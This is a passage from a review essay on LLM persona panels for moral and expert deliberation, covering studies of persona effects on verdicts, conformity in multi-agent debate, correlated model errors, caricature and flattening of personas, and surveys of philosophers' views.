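| Virtue ethicist | Rule 2 | Rule 3 |
| Catholic bioethicist | Rule 2 | – |
| Care ethicist | Rule 2 | – |
| Deontologist | – | Rule 3 |
| Legal adviser | – | Rule 2 |

Rule 2 won by four votes to two both times. Zohny describes it as a weighted lottery, but the lottery only breaks ties for the last ventilator, so Rules 2 and 3 would give ventilators to nearly the same people. The larger moral question is whether to take a ventilator away from one patient to save another. The first panel opposed this by four votes to two, and the second opposed it unanimously.

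According to Zohny's abstract, the new members changed the final positions of all four continuing personas. However, only three changed their votes, because the disability-rights advocate chose rule 2 in both debates.

The consequentialist's change is the most revealing because the persona seems to have changed its forecast as well as the weight it gave to public trust. In the first debate, it estimated that rule 1 would produce six to nine more survivors than a static allocation. In the second, it estimated that choosing rule 2 over rule 1 would reduce the number of survivors by less than 2%, or about one person at most. It then argued that public trust, lower legal risk and better staff retention outweighed that loss, reasoning that Zohny calls "adaptively convenient". Rule 2 appears to be a static allocation, so the two estimates conflict, and the persona offered no data for either.

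Zohny suggests that the legal adviser swayed the nurse and the consequentialist. This is plausible for the consequentialist, which mentioned litigation, but less clear for the nurse, which justified its vote mainly by the bond with the patient. The nurse in the second debate was also a new run with no memory of the first, so it did not change an earlier vote.

Zohny ran each panel only once, at a setting that lets answers vary between runs, so some votes might have differed even if the membership had stayed the same. Suppose each persona independently votes differently in 30% of repeat debates. At least three of four votes would then differ by chance about 8% of the time, or 31% of the time if the rate were 50%. Nobody has measured the real rate. The design also replaced two members at once, so it can't separate the deontologist's influence from the legal adviser's.

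The two debates show that a detailed persona file doesn't determine how the persona votes. They don't show how often membership matters, or whether rule 2 won on its merits or because o3 tends to favour it, which Zohny acknowledges is possible. The care ethicist also supported its claims with inaccurate citations. In the Uehiro Oxford Institute's *Press Replay on Ethics*, a plain-language account of the project, Zohny asks who should decide whether a persona is representative, and suggests peer review of the personas.

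### Six traits and 131 everyday disputes

Liu, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Socratic Debates*, ran a much larger experiment on persona traits such as age and politics. They used 131 disputes from "Am I the Asshole", a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and readers decide who was in the wrong. Human annotators had split evenly on every dispute. Four models judged each one on a scale from 1 (strongly blame the narrator) to 5 (strongly blame the others), where 3 corresponds to the human split.

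Each persona combined an age, a gender, a country, a social class, a political ideology and a personality profile. The researchers drew 500 personas at random from 10,800 possible combinations. For each dispute, they picked ten pairs of personas that disagreed and had them debate for up to five turns. The personas gave a new score after each turn.

Ideology and personality had the strongest effects on both judgement and persuasion. Gender and country had a statistically significant effect on blame only in GPT-4o, and social class had none in any model.

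| Trait | Effect on who gets the blame | Effect in debates |
|---|---|---|
| Political ideology | Libertarian-left personas blamed the narrator least, authoritarian-right personas most | Libertarian personas reached agreement more often |
| Personality | Open and agreeable personas blamed the narrator less, conscientious ones more | Personas low in openness or agreeableness reached agreement less often |
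| Age | Older personas blamed the narrator slightly more | 40-year-olds were less persuasive than 20- or 60-year-olds |
| Gender | In GPT-4o, male personas blamed the narrator more than female and non-binary ones | Results differed between models |
| Country | In GPT-4o, Chinese personas blamed the narrator most, French ones least | Brazilian and French personas were more persuasive, Indian ones less |
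| Social class | No significant effect | No clear trend |

Adding any persona also made a difference. Without one, GPT-4o averaged 2.86, higher than the average for every group of its personas, so it tended to blame the narrator more whichever persona it was given. In Llama 4 Maverick, an open-weight model from Meta, personas shifted blame the other way. This matters for disciplinary panels, because an experimenter who compares a sociologist persona only with the default answer could mistake a general effect of personas for an effect of sociology. Comparing it with a persona from an unrelated field would help to separate the two effects.

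Liu and colleagues also reversed the order of the two possible answers. This raised Llama's average from 2.71 to 3.05, removing its tendency to blame the narrator, but only moved GPT-4o's from 2.72 to 2.59. GPT-4o was very sensitive to point of view, however. Its average rose to 3.30 when the prompt asked it to imagine being the narrator and fell to 1.82 when asked to imagine being the narrator's opponent. A panel that mixes disinterested scholars with stakeholders such as nurses or patients may therefore produce disagreements that come from point of view and have little to do with expertise.

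The researchers wrote some of the personality effects into the prompts. The text for low agreeableness describes "a person of distrust, immorality, selfishness", and the text for high openness includes "your views are liberal". The second description mixes personality with politics, so it is unclear which made open personas more lenient. The researchers also instructed each persona to reflect every aspect of its identity in its judgement, which few people do when they read about a stranger's quarrel with a flatmate.

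Liu and colleagues note that many of their results match findings from human psychology, such as that older people tend to judge accidental harm more severely. But the models may have learned these patterns from published psychology, and the researchers didn't ask people who matched the 500 profiles to judge the 131 disputes. The original collection of disputes doesn't record the annotators' age, politics or nationality, so their judgments can't be matched to the profiles.

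### Medical specialists and a disputed diagnosis

Medical specialties are closer to academic disciplines than personality traits are. *Ask WhAI* (Moore, Kim and colleagues, 2025) simulated the care of a child who suddenly develops severe obsessive-compulsive disorder after an infection. Some doctors attribute such cases to PANDAS, a proposed condition in which the immune response to a streptococcal infection causes psychiatric symptoms. Specialists have disagreed about PANDAS for decades.

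GPT-4o agents played the doctors, who saw the child in turn and wrote in a shared medical record. Between appointments, the researchers paused the simulation and asked each agent privately what it believed. This kept the questions out of the record, where they might have influenced the other agents.

The specialists had the same information but started from different positions. The neurologist doubted that there was an infectious trigger, arguing that childhood infections are too common to prove a cause and that nobody had identified a specific antibody. The rheumatologist found one plausible because other inflammatory conditions, such as arthritis after a streptococcal infection, follow a similar pattern. The psychiatrist treated the case as ordinary obsessive-compulsive disorder with an unusually abrupt start, and the general paediatrician deferred to specialists. When the researchers asked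 the psychiatrist why it hadn't ordered a test for streptococcus, it replied that paediatricians order that test.

The roles also affected how the agents read new evidence. Moore and colleagues gave every agent a simulated bulletin in which the American Academy of Pediatrics recognised infection-triggered syndromes as a research focus. The paediatrician moved from sceptical to neutral by the third appointment and believed in an infectious cause by the fifteenth. Without the bulletin, it had only reached neutral by the fifteenth. Every agent except the neurologist changed its stance. The neurologist kept citing a 2008 study as a refutation, although Moore and colleagues say the study doesn't support that claim.

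The prompts supplied at least some of these differences, which look like real professional habits. The paediatrician's persona file describes the agent as cautious about overdiagnosis. It lists official guidance that doesn't endorse PANDAS, and cites another 2008 publication that "reinforces your caution". The researchers describe such files as setting an agent's "epistemic posture", and give a sceptical neurologist as an example. An agent with these instructions would probably be sceptical whatever GPT-4o had learned about paediatricians. To test what the specialty contributes, the researchers could have given each agent only its job title, or given the paediatrician's file to an agent with the title of rheumatologist.

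The paediatrician agent became less cautious when the researchers changed the question slightly. They asked for the ten most likely diagnoses and then for the agent's top belief, instead of asking whether the illness had an infectious trigger. By the third appointment, the paediatrician answered PANS, a broader category that includes PANDAS. The researchers attribute the shift to the word "diagnoses", which seemed to override the persona. A real paediatrician might also answer the two questions differently, but the result makes it risky to treat one answer as the view of a specialty.

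### Whether an expert label improves accuracy

On factual questions, researchers can check whether an expert persona makes a model more accurate. In the tests described earlier, Xiao and colleagues found no gain in accuracy, and Hu and colleagues found a loss. *Prompting for Policy* (Iadisernia and Camassa, 2025) tested personas on economic forecasts, which also allowed a comparison with real experts.

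Every quarter, the European Central Bank asks a panel of professional forecasters to predict inflation, growth and unemployment in the euro area. Iadisernia and Camassa selected 2,368 descriptions of economists from a public collection of synthetic personas. They had GPT-4o play each economist and answer 50 rounds of the survey, from 2013 to 2025. The prompts included the central bank's latest press release and current economic data. For comparison, GPT-4o also answered each round 100 times with the description removed.

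The descriptions made no measurable difference to accuracy. The typical errors with and without them differed by 0.01 percentage points, a gap that could easily arise by chance (p = 0.31). Either way, GPT-4o's median forecast was about as accurate as the human panel's, including for 2024 and 2025, which came after its training data ended.

However, the baseline may still have implied some expertise. The sample prompt begins by telling the model that it is taking part in the Survey of Professional Forecasters, and this line probably remained after the researchers removed the description. If so, they tested whether a detailed biography improves on an implied professional role, but not whether the role itself helps.

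Some studies, however, have found that personas help. Iadisernia and Camassa cite Hansen and colleagues, who simulated the American equivalent of the survey and found that forecasts became less accurate without personas. Hansen's team had written its personas by hand from the backgrounds of the actual participants, including their education and employers. Iadisernia and Camassa also cite Kong and colleagues, who found that role-play prompts improved reasoning on several benchmarks. The benefit of an expert persona therefore seems to depend on the task, the model and what the persona adds to the prompt. In qualitative coding, where a researcher sorts passages of text into categories, *Temperature and Persona Shape LLM Agent Consensus With Minimal Accuracy Gains* (2025) reports that personas influenced whether agents agreed but did little to improve accuracy.

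A sociologist persona could help a moral panel mainly by raising considerations that the default answer leaves out, rather than by making it more accurate. But the economist personas' forecasts also varied much less than those of human forecasters. For next year's inflation, the standard deviation was 0.04 percentage points among the personas and 0.24 among the humans. For growth and unemployment, the personas' spread was also less than a fifth of the humans'. GPT-4o gave almost the same number for every persona, even though their descriptions covered different research interests. Personas may differ more on moral questions, which leave more room for interpretation than a forecast based on one press release.

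### What debate does to a persona

A persona that starts with a distinctive view may not keep it. In *Persona Inconstancy in Multi-Agent LLM Collaboration*, Baltaji, Hemmatian and Varshney (2024) gave GPT-3.5 Turbo agents different nationalities and asked them questions from international opinion surveys. Each agent first answered privately. The researchers dropped agents whose answers didn't fit the survey data for their country, then put the rest into groups of five to discuss the question. Afterwards, each agent answered privately again.

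In debates where one agent disagreed with the other four, the lone dissenter changed its private answer 46% of the time, and 88% of those changes were to the group's final answer. Agents in the majority changed their answers 31% of the time. Even when all five agents started with the same opinion, 15% of the answers changed, so pressure from a majority did not cause all of the changes.

People who disagree with a group are usually much less likely to give in if they have one ally. Having an ally helped the agents less, and in groups that split three to two, members of the minority still changed their answers 44% of the time. Agents were also more likely to change their answers when the group held many different opinions, whereas people are swayed mainly by a dominant majority. A simulated committee can therefore appear to reach consensus as a human one would, even though its members change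 their answers under different conditions.

Some agents lost their personas altogether. During collaborative discussions, an agent spoke as someone of the wrong nationality about once in every 200 messages. Instructions to debate and stand firm reduced this to about once in 5,500. They also slightly reduced the share of final answers that no agent had previously given, from 1.6% to 1.1%. Both measures fell even though Baltaji and colleagues state in their abstract that debate instructions increase inconstancy.

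GPT-3.5 Turbo is now a very old model, but the problem persists in newer ones. *Do as We Do, Not as You Think* (2025) reports that several models conformed on reasoning tasks. How much they conformed depended on the size of the majority and the length of the interaction. Richer personas and prompting the models to reflect showed promise in reducing conformity. *PICon* (2026) compares eight persona agents with 63 people under repeated questioning. It checks whether answers contradict earlier answers, conflict with known facts or change when a question is repeated. None of the agents did well on all three checks.

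Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025), in *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate*, studied debate between models without personas. They selected 1,000 recent disputes from the same Reddit forum on which commenters had disagreed, and had GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash assign blame. In one format, two models gave their verdicts simultaneously, read each other's explanations and judged again, for up to four rounds. The researchers told the models to change their verdicts if necessary, but not merely to reach consensus.

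| Simultaneous debate | Share of disputes in which each model changed its first verdict |
|---|---|
| Claude and GPT-4.1 | Claude 28.2%, GPT-4.1 3.1% |
| Claude and Gemini | Claude 34.1%, Gemini 33.3% |
| GPT-4.1 and Gemini | GPT-4.1 0.6%, Gemini 41.2% |

In this table, GPT-4.1 changed its verdict in only six of its 1,000 debates with Gemini. But in the other format, where models spoke in turn, it conformed strongly, and its verdicts depended on the speaking order.

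Sachdeva and van Nuenen explain this by separating two tendencies. Inertia is a model's tendency to repeat its own last verdict, and conformity is its tendency to adopt verdicts that others have given. They estimate both by giving each possible verdict a score:

score = model's usual preference + effect of the dispute + α × (1 if the model chose this verdict last round, otherwise 0) + γ₁ × (times others chose it in earlier rounds) + γ₂ × (times others chose it earlier in this round)

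A verdict with a higher score is more likely. The α term measures inertia and the two γ terms measure conformity. If α were 2, for example, choosing a verdict in one round would multiply the odds of choosing it again in the next by e², or about 7.4. In a simultaneous debate, every model gives its first verdict before it sees any other model's, so inertia can make it more likely to keep that verdict. A model that speaks second has no earlier verdict in the first round, so only conformity applies.

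This may also explain why Liu and colleagues found no significant effect when they reversed the speaking order. Their personas had all judged the dispute privately before the debate began. Order probably matters most when an agent hears someone else's opinion before forming its own. CogniAlign's agents write separately in the first round, so they form their opinions before seeing anyone else's.

In the medical simulation, the agents read one another's notes, and Moore and colleagues found that the order of appointments clearly affected the results. They tried six sequences of appointments and averaged three runs of each. The paediatrician's belief in an infectious cause rose most when the child saw the rheumatologist early, and stayed lower when the rheumatologist was left out. The paediatrician's final opinion therefore partly reflected the appointment schedule.

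### Why agents on one model are not independent witnesses

Agents that run on one model share training data and learned habits, so they resemble four witnesses who describe a car after reading the same mistaken newspaper report. Agreement among those witnesses adds almost no evidence. It would be strong evidence if their errors were independent, because if each witness were wrong 20% of the time, all four would be wrong only 0.16% of the time.

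Shared errors quickly reduce the value of a panel. By a standard formula, if n agents' errors have a pairwise correlation of ρ, averaging their answers is only as useful as averaging n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent answers. With a correlation of 0.8, four agents are worth about 1.2 independent ones, and 100 agents about 1.25. The 0.8 is only an illustration, since nobody has measured the correlation for moral panels.

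In the economic forecasts, for example, a reader who treated the 2,368 personas as independent forecasters might calculate that the standard error of their average inflation forecast was 0.04 / √2,368, or less than 0.001 percentage points. The personas' median forecast for the following year missed by 0.95 points on average. Human forecasters also share errors, and their median missed by 1.00 points, but their visible disagreement gave some warning of the uncertainty.

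Shared errors can also pass for agreement between disciplines. In the PANDAS case, all four of Moore and colleagues' simulated specialists assumed that the diagnosis required the child to have a current streptococcal infection. The researchers found this odd, because doctors accept other conditions that appear after an infection has gone. Since all four specialists were copies of GPT-4o, they may have repeated one misconception, which makes their agreement less persuasive than agreement among four real specialists would be.

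*Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Chen, Tong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether different roles lead a group to more varied ideas. Groups of agents, all running on DeepSeek-V3, wrote research proposals on 20 topics in artificial intelligence, with 50 separate discussions per topic for each type of group. The researchers measured variety with the Vendi score, which estimates how many distinct ideas a collection effectively contains. For n ideas, the score ranges from 1 if they are all the same to n if they have nothing in common.

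Panels of agents playing experts from different fields produced the least varied proposals of the five group types, scoring 4.65 for variety across 1,000 proposals. Groups playing first-year doctoral students scored highest, at 8.08. On neuroscience, the experts repeatedly focused on multi-scale models, synaptic plasticity and clinical applications, while the students proposed work on attention, memory replay and alternatives to the usual way of training neural networks. A model judge rated the experts' proposals slightly better overall, at 8.50 out of 10 against 7.88, but rated the students' proposals as more workable.

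The cause is less clear than the result. Chen and colleagues attribute the result to a combination of expertise and hierarchy, because senior agents produced slightly more variety than junior ones when both discussed ideas as equals. Yet their description of the interdisciplinary panel doesn't mention a leader. The score also measures variety between discussions, so a panel could explore many ideas in each session and still score low if it reached similar proposals every time. The study also concerned research proposals rather than moral judgements. Even so, the result casts doubt on the assumption that assigning different disciplines will produce a wider range of ideas.

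Using different models is an obvious remedy. When Chen and colleagues used DeepSeek-V3, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 for the three members of a panel, the interdisciplinary panels' average score within a topic rose from 2.20 to 2.94, or 34%. But this compares five topics with mixed models against 20 topics with one model. Elsewhere in the paper, they report a score of 3.09 for what appears to be the same single-model panel, and against that baseline mixing models would bring no gain.

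The evidence is stronger in one respect for the student groups, which scored 3.40 with mixed models and 2.75 with DeepSeek-V3 alone over all 20 topics, and improved on 19 of them. But in the smaller test on five topics, mixing models didn't help the students. Mixing models probably adds variety, but these experiments don't show how much.

Different models do at least begin with different views on moral questions. In the first round of Sachdeva and van Nuenen's simultaneous debates, GPT-4.1 cleared the person who posted the dispute in 79% to 85% of cases, while Gemini did in about 51%. Pairs of models immediately agreed on only 53% to 66% of the disputes. A panel made up only of GPT-4.1 agents would lack much of this disagreement.

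But mixing models also creates a problem, because some models change their positions more easily than others. Suppose a sociologist persona runs on GPT-4.1 and a neuroscientist persona runs on Gemini. If they behave as those models did without personas, most debates that reach agreement will end on the sociologist's position because of the models, not the disciplines. A designer could check for this by repeating each debate with the models swapped.

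### A different answer and an expert's answer

An experiment can show that a persona changes a model's output without showing that it brings the output closer to the views of the people it represents. Suppose a model calls kidney sales wrong in 50% of runs without a persona and in 70% with a sociologist persona. That effect is large and might well replicate. But if 40% of real sociologists think kidney sales are wrong, the persona has moved the model from 10 points away from them to 30 points away.

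None of the moral or medical experiments above could detect this, because the researchers didn't put the same cases to matching experts. Baltaji and colleagues compared their agents with survey data, but from national populations. Iadisernia and Camassa had real experts' answers to the same questions, but those questions were about economics. For moral questions, researchers first need to establish what the experts believe.

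## Measuring caricature in the text of the arguments

Researchers can look for one kind of failure without knowing what the experts believe. If a persona talks about its own identity whatever the question, this will show in its choice of words, which is easy to measure. Cheng, Piccardi and Yang (2023) introduced one of the first methods for measuring this in *CoMPosT*. They tested it on demographic groups, but the same steps would work for sociologist or neuroscientist personas.

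### How CoMPosT works

The name stands for four things that describe any simulation: context, model, persona and topic. In a panel debate, for example, the context is the debate format and the prompt's wording, the model might be GPT-4o, the persona might be the sociologist, and the topic might be kidney sales. Changing any of these can change the result, so a caricature score applies only to one combination, not to the sociologist persona in general.

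Cheng and colleagues built on a 1975 definition by David Perkins, in which a caricature exaggerates the features that set its subject apart, as when a cartoon enlarges a politician's big nose. A caricature must be recognizable as well as exaggerated, so the method measures two properties. Individuation is how easily a classifier can tell the persona's text from default text. Exaggeration is how far the persona's typical features displace the topic.

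1. The model writes 100 texts as the persona on the topic, 100 as an unspecified "person" on the same topic, and 100 as the persona with no topic.
2. Software converts each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together. A classifier learns from 80% of the on-topic texts and then guesses who wrote the remaining 20%. Its accuracy is the individuation score. If it does no better than chance (0.5), the persona can't be a caricature and the test ends.
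3. A statistical comparison picks out the words that distinguish the persona's texts without a topic from the unspecified person's texts on the topic. For a conservative on personal care and style, the persona words included "government", "responsibility" and "traditional", and the topic words included "skincare", "products" and "style".
4. The average embeddings of the two word lists form the ends of an axis, and the exaggeration score is the position of the persona's on-topic texts along it.

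The position, s, is the average cosine similarity between the texts and the axis, a number from −1 to 1 that measures how closely two directions agree. Cheng and colleagues then rescale it:

exaggeration = [s(persona on topic) − s(person on topic)] / [s(persona, no topic) − s(person on topic)]

A score of 0 means the persona keeps to the topic as closely as the unspecified person does. A score of 1 means its answers lean towards its identity as much as they do when no topic is given.

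### Which personas became caricatures

Cheng and colleagues gave GPT-4 fifteen personas: five racial or ethnic groups, three genders, three political positions, three ages and an unspecified person. The personas posted comments to an online forum on 30 subjects, each in a general and a specific version. Half the subjects came from the how-to site WikiHow and half from ProCon.org, which lists public controversies. The personas also answered 30 contentious questions from American opinion surveys, with the multiple-choice options removed.

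The classifier distinguished every persona from the default at better than chance accuracy. In the interviews, its average accuracy exceeded 0.95 for every persona, so individuation alone could not separate good simulations from bad ones.

The exaggeration scores varied more. In the forum, they were highest for the nonbinary, Black, Hispanic, Middle-Eastern and conservative personas. When the topic was how to read guitar music, nonbinary personas wrote about authenticity and the limits of gender and barely mentioned reading music, while the man persona praised a guide for its clear steps and examples.

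Scores were also higher for general topics than specific ones, and for uncontroversial topics than controversial ones. In a separate test, Cheng and colleagues narrowed the topic in five stages, from "health" to a question about the best thing someone had done for their mental health during a very dark period, and exaggeration fell as they narrowed it. The same may be true of moral panels. A persona asked whether organ markets are wrong has little to discuss except its own field, whereas a proposal with a fixed price, a waiting period and a ban on foreign buyers gives it details to address.

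### Stereotype and caricature

A stereotype is a generalisation about a social group, such as the idea that women do the housework. Caricatures often draw on stereotypes, but a text can contain one without the other. When given no topic, GPT-4's woman persona wrote happily about a new vacuum cleaner, which is a stereotype. But the persona had low exaggeration scores, because it mostly kept to the topic when given one.

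A sociologist persona could fail in the same way if it discussed the details of kidney sales but assumed that all sociologists oppose markets. CoMPosT would give this persona a low caricature score. Conversely, a persona that cited the same true findings in every debate would be a caricature even if it used no stereotypes.

### Adding text by real people

CoMPosT compares a model's output only with other output from the same model. A neuroscientist persona that repeated the model's default answer word for word would score 0 for exaggeration, although it would be useless as a simulation of a neuroscientist. Cheng and colleagues therefore describe the absence of caricature as necessary but not sufficient for a good simulation.

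Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024), in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups*, compared written answers from 3,200 people with those of four models across 16 American identities, such as Black women, Baby Boomers and people with impaired vision. Some participants answered as themselves, while others imitated a group to which they didn't belong. The researchers removed explicit identity words from the answers so that phrases like "as a woman" could not affect the comparison.

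They used the two sets of human answers to test for misportrayal, in which a persona resembles outsiders' imitations of a group more than the group's own answers. For a question about what it is like to have a given identity in America, they made 24 comparisons per identity, using four models and six measures of similarity. The White persona was significantly closer to the imitations in 23 of them, the persona with impaired vision in 18 and the nonbinary persona in 16. On political questions, the effect largely disappeared for the White persona but remained for the other two. When asked about immigration, one persona with impaired vision said it could not see the crowds at the border, which is a sighted person's idea of what a blind person would say.

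Wang and colleagues also found that the models flattened groups, giving less varied answers than the group's members did. This held for nearly every model, identity and measure of diversity. When the researchers sorted each answer into one of five categories, 100 answers from GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 typically covered only three. Nonbinary personas often complained that people ignored their pronouns, while nonbinary participants disagreed about pronouns and about who counts as nonbinary.

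Flattening and exaggeration are different failures. One hundred identical, sensible answers about guitar music would be flat but not exaggerated. Answers about being nonbinary could vary and still be exaggerated, if each overstated a different aspect of it.

Some panel designers may only want a wide range of ideas, whether or not the personas are faithful. Wang and colleagues found that identity labels were unnecessary for this purpose. Random personas, with details such as a cat named George, tended to produce the widest range of answers in three of the four models, while star signs and personality types did well in the fourth. A designer should therefore credit the disciplines with broadening the debate only if a disciplinary panel produces a wider range of ideas than a panel of random personas.

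### Tests on occupations

Later researchers have applied parts of these methods to occupations, though not to academic disciplines in moral debates. *Are Economists Always More Introverted?* (2025) comes closest. Its judge model reads a persona's text and guesses whether the writer has an investigative occupation, such as economist, or another type, such as a social occupation like nurse. This resembles CoMPosT's individuation test. A correct guess shows that the occupation affected the text, but not whether the text portrays the occupation accurately.

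*PersonaFactory* (2026) describes a system that rewrites users' prompts in the voices of invented people, and one of its examples is an absurd caricature. The original prompt was about baking a pie and putting a grandmother's name on the tin, and had nothing to do with finance. In the rewritten version, a recruitment specialist in financial technology mentions "KPIs" of flavour and asks whether the name counts as an asset on the ledger.

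*What Would GPT Click* (2026) compared simulated written answers with those of real participants in website design tests. Simulating each participant separately produced answers that were slightly less similar to the human ones, and much less diverse, than simulating the whole group in a single prompt. Someone designing a debate could similarly ask for the views of 20 differing neuroscientists in one prompt instead of running "a neuroscientist" 20 times. However, the paper attributes the difference mainly to how poorly the separate simulations performed, so the group prompt is not necessarily good.

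### Why personas turn into caricatures

Wang and colleagues trace models' misportrayal of groups to their training text. People rarely state their identity when they write online, so a phrase like "the Asian person" often comes from someone outside the group. A model asked to speak as a member of that group then draws on what outsiders have written about it.

This could affect professions too. Neuroscientists publish a great deal, but journal articles seldom contain the words "as a neuroscientist". Those words are more common in interviews, popular science and advertising, where neuroscientists are expected to talk about brain chemicals. A persona prompt may therefore lead the model to draw on popular accounts of neuroscience rather than the work of neuroscientists, though this is untested.

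Wang and colleagues ran an indirect test for demographic groups. They replaced labels such as "a Black man" with names such as Darnell Pierre, since names appear beside text that people wrote themselves. The answers of Black personas often moved closer to those of Black participants, though not all the way. The answers of White personas improved less. But a name also makes race less prominent than a label does, so the improvement might not come from the training text.

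One proposed cause of caricature is the prominence of the label. Most of a person's characteristics are irrelevant to any given question, but a model may treat everything in the prompt as an instruction. Michailidis, Törnberg and Santos (2026), in *From Caricature to Collective Artifact*, tested this by deleting statements from personas based on participants in the 2020 American National Election Studies survey. The full personas included a party label, a past vote, and lists of what the person loved and hated. Agents with these full personas rated both parties from 0 to 100, and the gap between the ratings was about 15 points wider than among the real participants.

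Deleting the love and hate lists brought the rating gap down to the human level. But it had almost no effect on the agents' descriptions of the other party, in which every Democratic agent called Republicans hypocritical, selfish and mean, and vice versa. Those descriptions changed only when the researchers also deleted the party label. With both the party label and the vote deleted too, the rating gap fell below the human one, so no version of the persona matched humans on every measure.

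When Michailidis and colleagues also told half the agents that they loved soccer and the other half that they hated it, political polarisation stayed the same. The agents divided more over soccer as the political statements disappeared. This fits the idea that models act on whatever stands out in the prompt, which the researchers offer only as a possible explanation. The problem may be worse for disciplinary personas, because a prompt like "you are an expert in neuroscience" contains only the label.

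Results conflict on whether more detailed personas are a remedy for caricature. *Scaling Law in LLM Simulated Personality* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2025) found that more detailed and realistic profiles improved simulations of personality. *LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch* (2025) reports that personas became more positive in tone as models wrote more of their details, with words like "love", "proud" and "community" common in the longest descriptions.

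Nudo, Pandolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Exaggeration in LLM Social Agents*, found that using details from real people had both benefits and drawbacks. They simulated 1,186 X users who had discussed the 2024 American election, and compared each agent's replies with the user's own replies to the same posts. Some agents received only the user's political leaning, while others received the user's biography and 30 past posts. With the extra material, DeepSeek's replies for Republican users matched their politics 95% of the time, up from 45%. But for politically neutral users, the share of neutral replies fell from 71% to 13%.

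The agents also overused political symbols. About 4% of the real replies contained a hashtag, compared with more than 49% of those from Mistral's models. The rainbow emoji appeared nearly 20 times as often in DeepSeek's replies as in the real ones. Nudo and colleagues suggest that models learn to favour slogans and labels because these are good predictors of the surrounding text, but the researchers didn't test this by changing the training.

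The remaining explanation is that training pushes models towards typical answers. Wang and colleagues argue that the standard training objective rewards the likelier output and so erases differences within a group. That is doubtful as it stands, because the objective penalises a model for giving a low probability to the word that came next in the text. This favours reproducing the variation within a group, provided that the model can tell which texts came from that group. Suppose 60% of sociologists' texts continue with "yes" and 40% with "no", as in the earlier toy example. If the model gives "yes" a probability of q, its average penalty is −0.6 ln q − 0.4 ln(1 − q). The penalty is lowest, at 0.67, when q is 0.6, and rises to 1.42 when q is 0.97, the persona's share in that example.

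Later training, which teaches chatbots to give answers that people rate highly, may cause more of the flattening. Wang and colleagues suspect it made the two GPT models especially flat. But they also tested a model tuned on data without the usual moralising answers, and its answers were still less diverse than people's. They didn't compare any model before and after this later training, which would be the most direct test.

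They tried raising the temperature, which makes a model's choice of words more random. GPT-4 reached human levels of variety on only one of four measures, the share of unusual words and phrases, and by that point it was writing nonsense. So the lack of variety probably isn't due only to how the program picks words from the model's probabilities.

### A neuroscientist who always mentions cortisol

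In the CogniAlign system, Abrar and colleagues gave dopamine and cortisol as examples in the neuroscientist's prompt, and cortisol appeared in both main debates. In a hypothetical CoMPosT test of a persona that explains every dilemma through such chemicals, a researcher collects 100 of its answers about kidney sales, 100 default answers and 100 statements the persona makes without being asked a question. The classifier identifies the persona 98% of the time. On the axis, the persona's answers average 0.20, the default answers −0.20 and the statements without a question 0.30. The exaggeration score is (0.20 + 0.20) / (0.30 + 0.20) = 0.8, which is very high.

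It is fair to object that neuroscientists ought to talk about the brain, since one who never used a technical term would add little to a panel. Professions differ in this respect from the groups that Cheng and colleagues tested. Being nonbinary has almost no bearing on how to read guitar music, so the default answer is a reasonable standard for a nonbinary persona on that topic. But expertise should change the answer to a question it bears on, and CoMPosT can't distinguish relevant expertise from an irrelevant display of it.

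The persona's score has to be compared with that of human experts. Suppose real neuroscientists answer the same question about kidney sales, and their texts have an average position of −0.10. They score (−0.10 + 0.20) / (0.30 + 0.20) = 0.2, so the persona, at 0.8, has exaggerated by 0.6. If the neuroscientists also scored 0.8, the persona would not be exaggerating, however technical it sounded. If the persona scored 0.2 and the neuroscientists 0.8, the persona would sound too little like a neuroscientist.

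The comparison also has to cover several questions, because the right amount of neuroscience depends on the question. The table gives invented figures for the share of answers that mention dopamine or cortisol.

| Question (invented figures) | Persona | Real neuroscientists |
|---|---|---|
| Should people be allowed to sell a kidney? | 92% | 6% |
| Was Heinz right to steal the drug? | 90% | 4% |
| Should courts be able to force people with addictions into treatment? | 95% | 70% |

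Dopamine is central to research on addiction, so the persona's vocabulary is nearly appropriate in the last row, but it is out of place in the other two. The caricature is evident because the persona's figures hardly change from one question to the next, while the experts' figures do.

Journal articles would be a poor source of human text, since a paper on dopamine receptors will mention dopamine far more often than its author would when giving an opinion on kidney sales. The neuroscientists should instead write answers of the same length as the persona's and for the same audience. CogniAlign's neuroscientist persona has to argue "strictly through a neuroscientific lens", and human experts given that instruction would also talk about the brain more than usual. A researcher could therefore give the instruction to half the neuroscientists and ask the others simply for their views. Comparing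 the persona with the first group would show whether it follows the instruction as an expert would, and comparing the two groups would show whether the instruction itself produces the caricature.

A researcher could also use imitators, as Wang and colleagues did, by asking sociologists and members of the public to answer in the role of a neuroscientist, then checking whether the persona resembles these imitations more than it resembles the neuroscientists. To find out where a caricature comes from, the researcher could delete the two sample arguments from CogniAlign's prompt, as Michailidis and colleagues deleted statements from theirs. If cortisol disappeared from the debates, it would have come from the designers' examples rather than the model's idea of a neuroscientist.

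Even a close match in wording would not show that a persona reaches the same verdicts as the experts. Nudo and colleagues point out that measures based on vocabulary score "I'll vote for X" and "I'll not vote for X" as almost identical. Embeddings capture more of the meaning, but averaging them over 100 texts can still hide which side each text took. A persona could mention dopamine and cortisol as often as neuroscientists do and still oppose kidney sales when most neuroscientists favour them.

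## Surveys of what real experts believe about moral questions

To check a persona's verdicts, a researcher needs to know how real experts' opinions divide. Philosophy has the most detailed record of this, while some of the sciences included in moral panels have almost none.

### What philosophers believe

The 2020 PhilPapers Survey was an online questionnaire about philosophical views. Its organisers invited 7,685 academics, and 1,785 (23%) completed it. In Australia, Canada, Ireland, New Zealand, the UK and the US, they invited all regular faculty in philosophy departments that had at least four members and offered an undergraduate degree. Elsewhere, they invited only philosophers who had published in English. Everyone received 40 main questions and ten more drawn at random from another 60, and 925 people went on to answer all 100. Respondents could accept an answer or lean towards it, endorse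 several answers, or write in their own.

| Question | Share who accept or lean towards each answer |
|---|---|
| Which theory of ethics is right? | Virtue ethics (good character) 37.0%, deontology (duties) 32.1%, consequentialism (outcomes) 30.6%, other 18.2% |
| Is moral realism true, so that there are moral facts? | Yes 62.1%, no 26.1%, other 11.8% |
| Should one divert a trolley from five people towards one? | Yes 63.4%, no 13.3%, other 23.4% |
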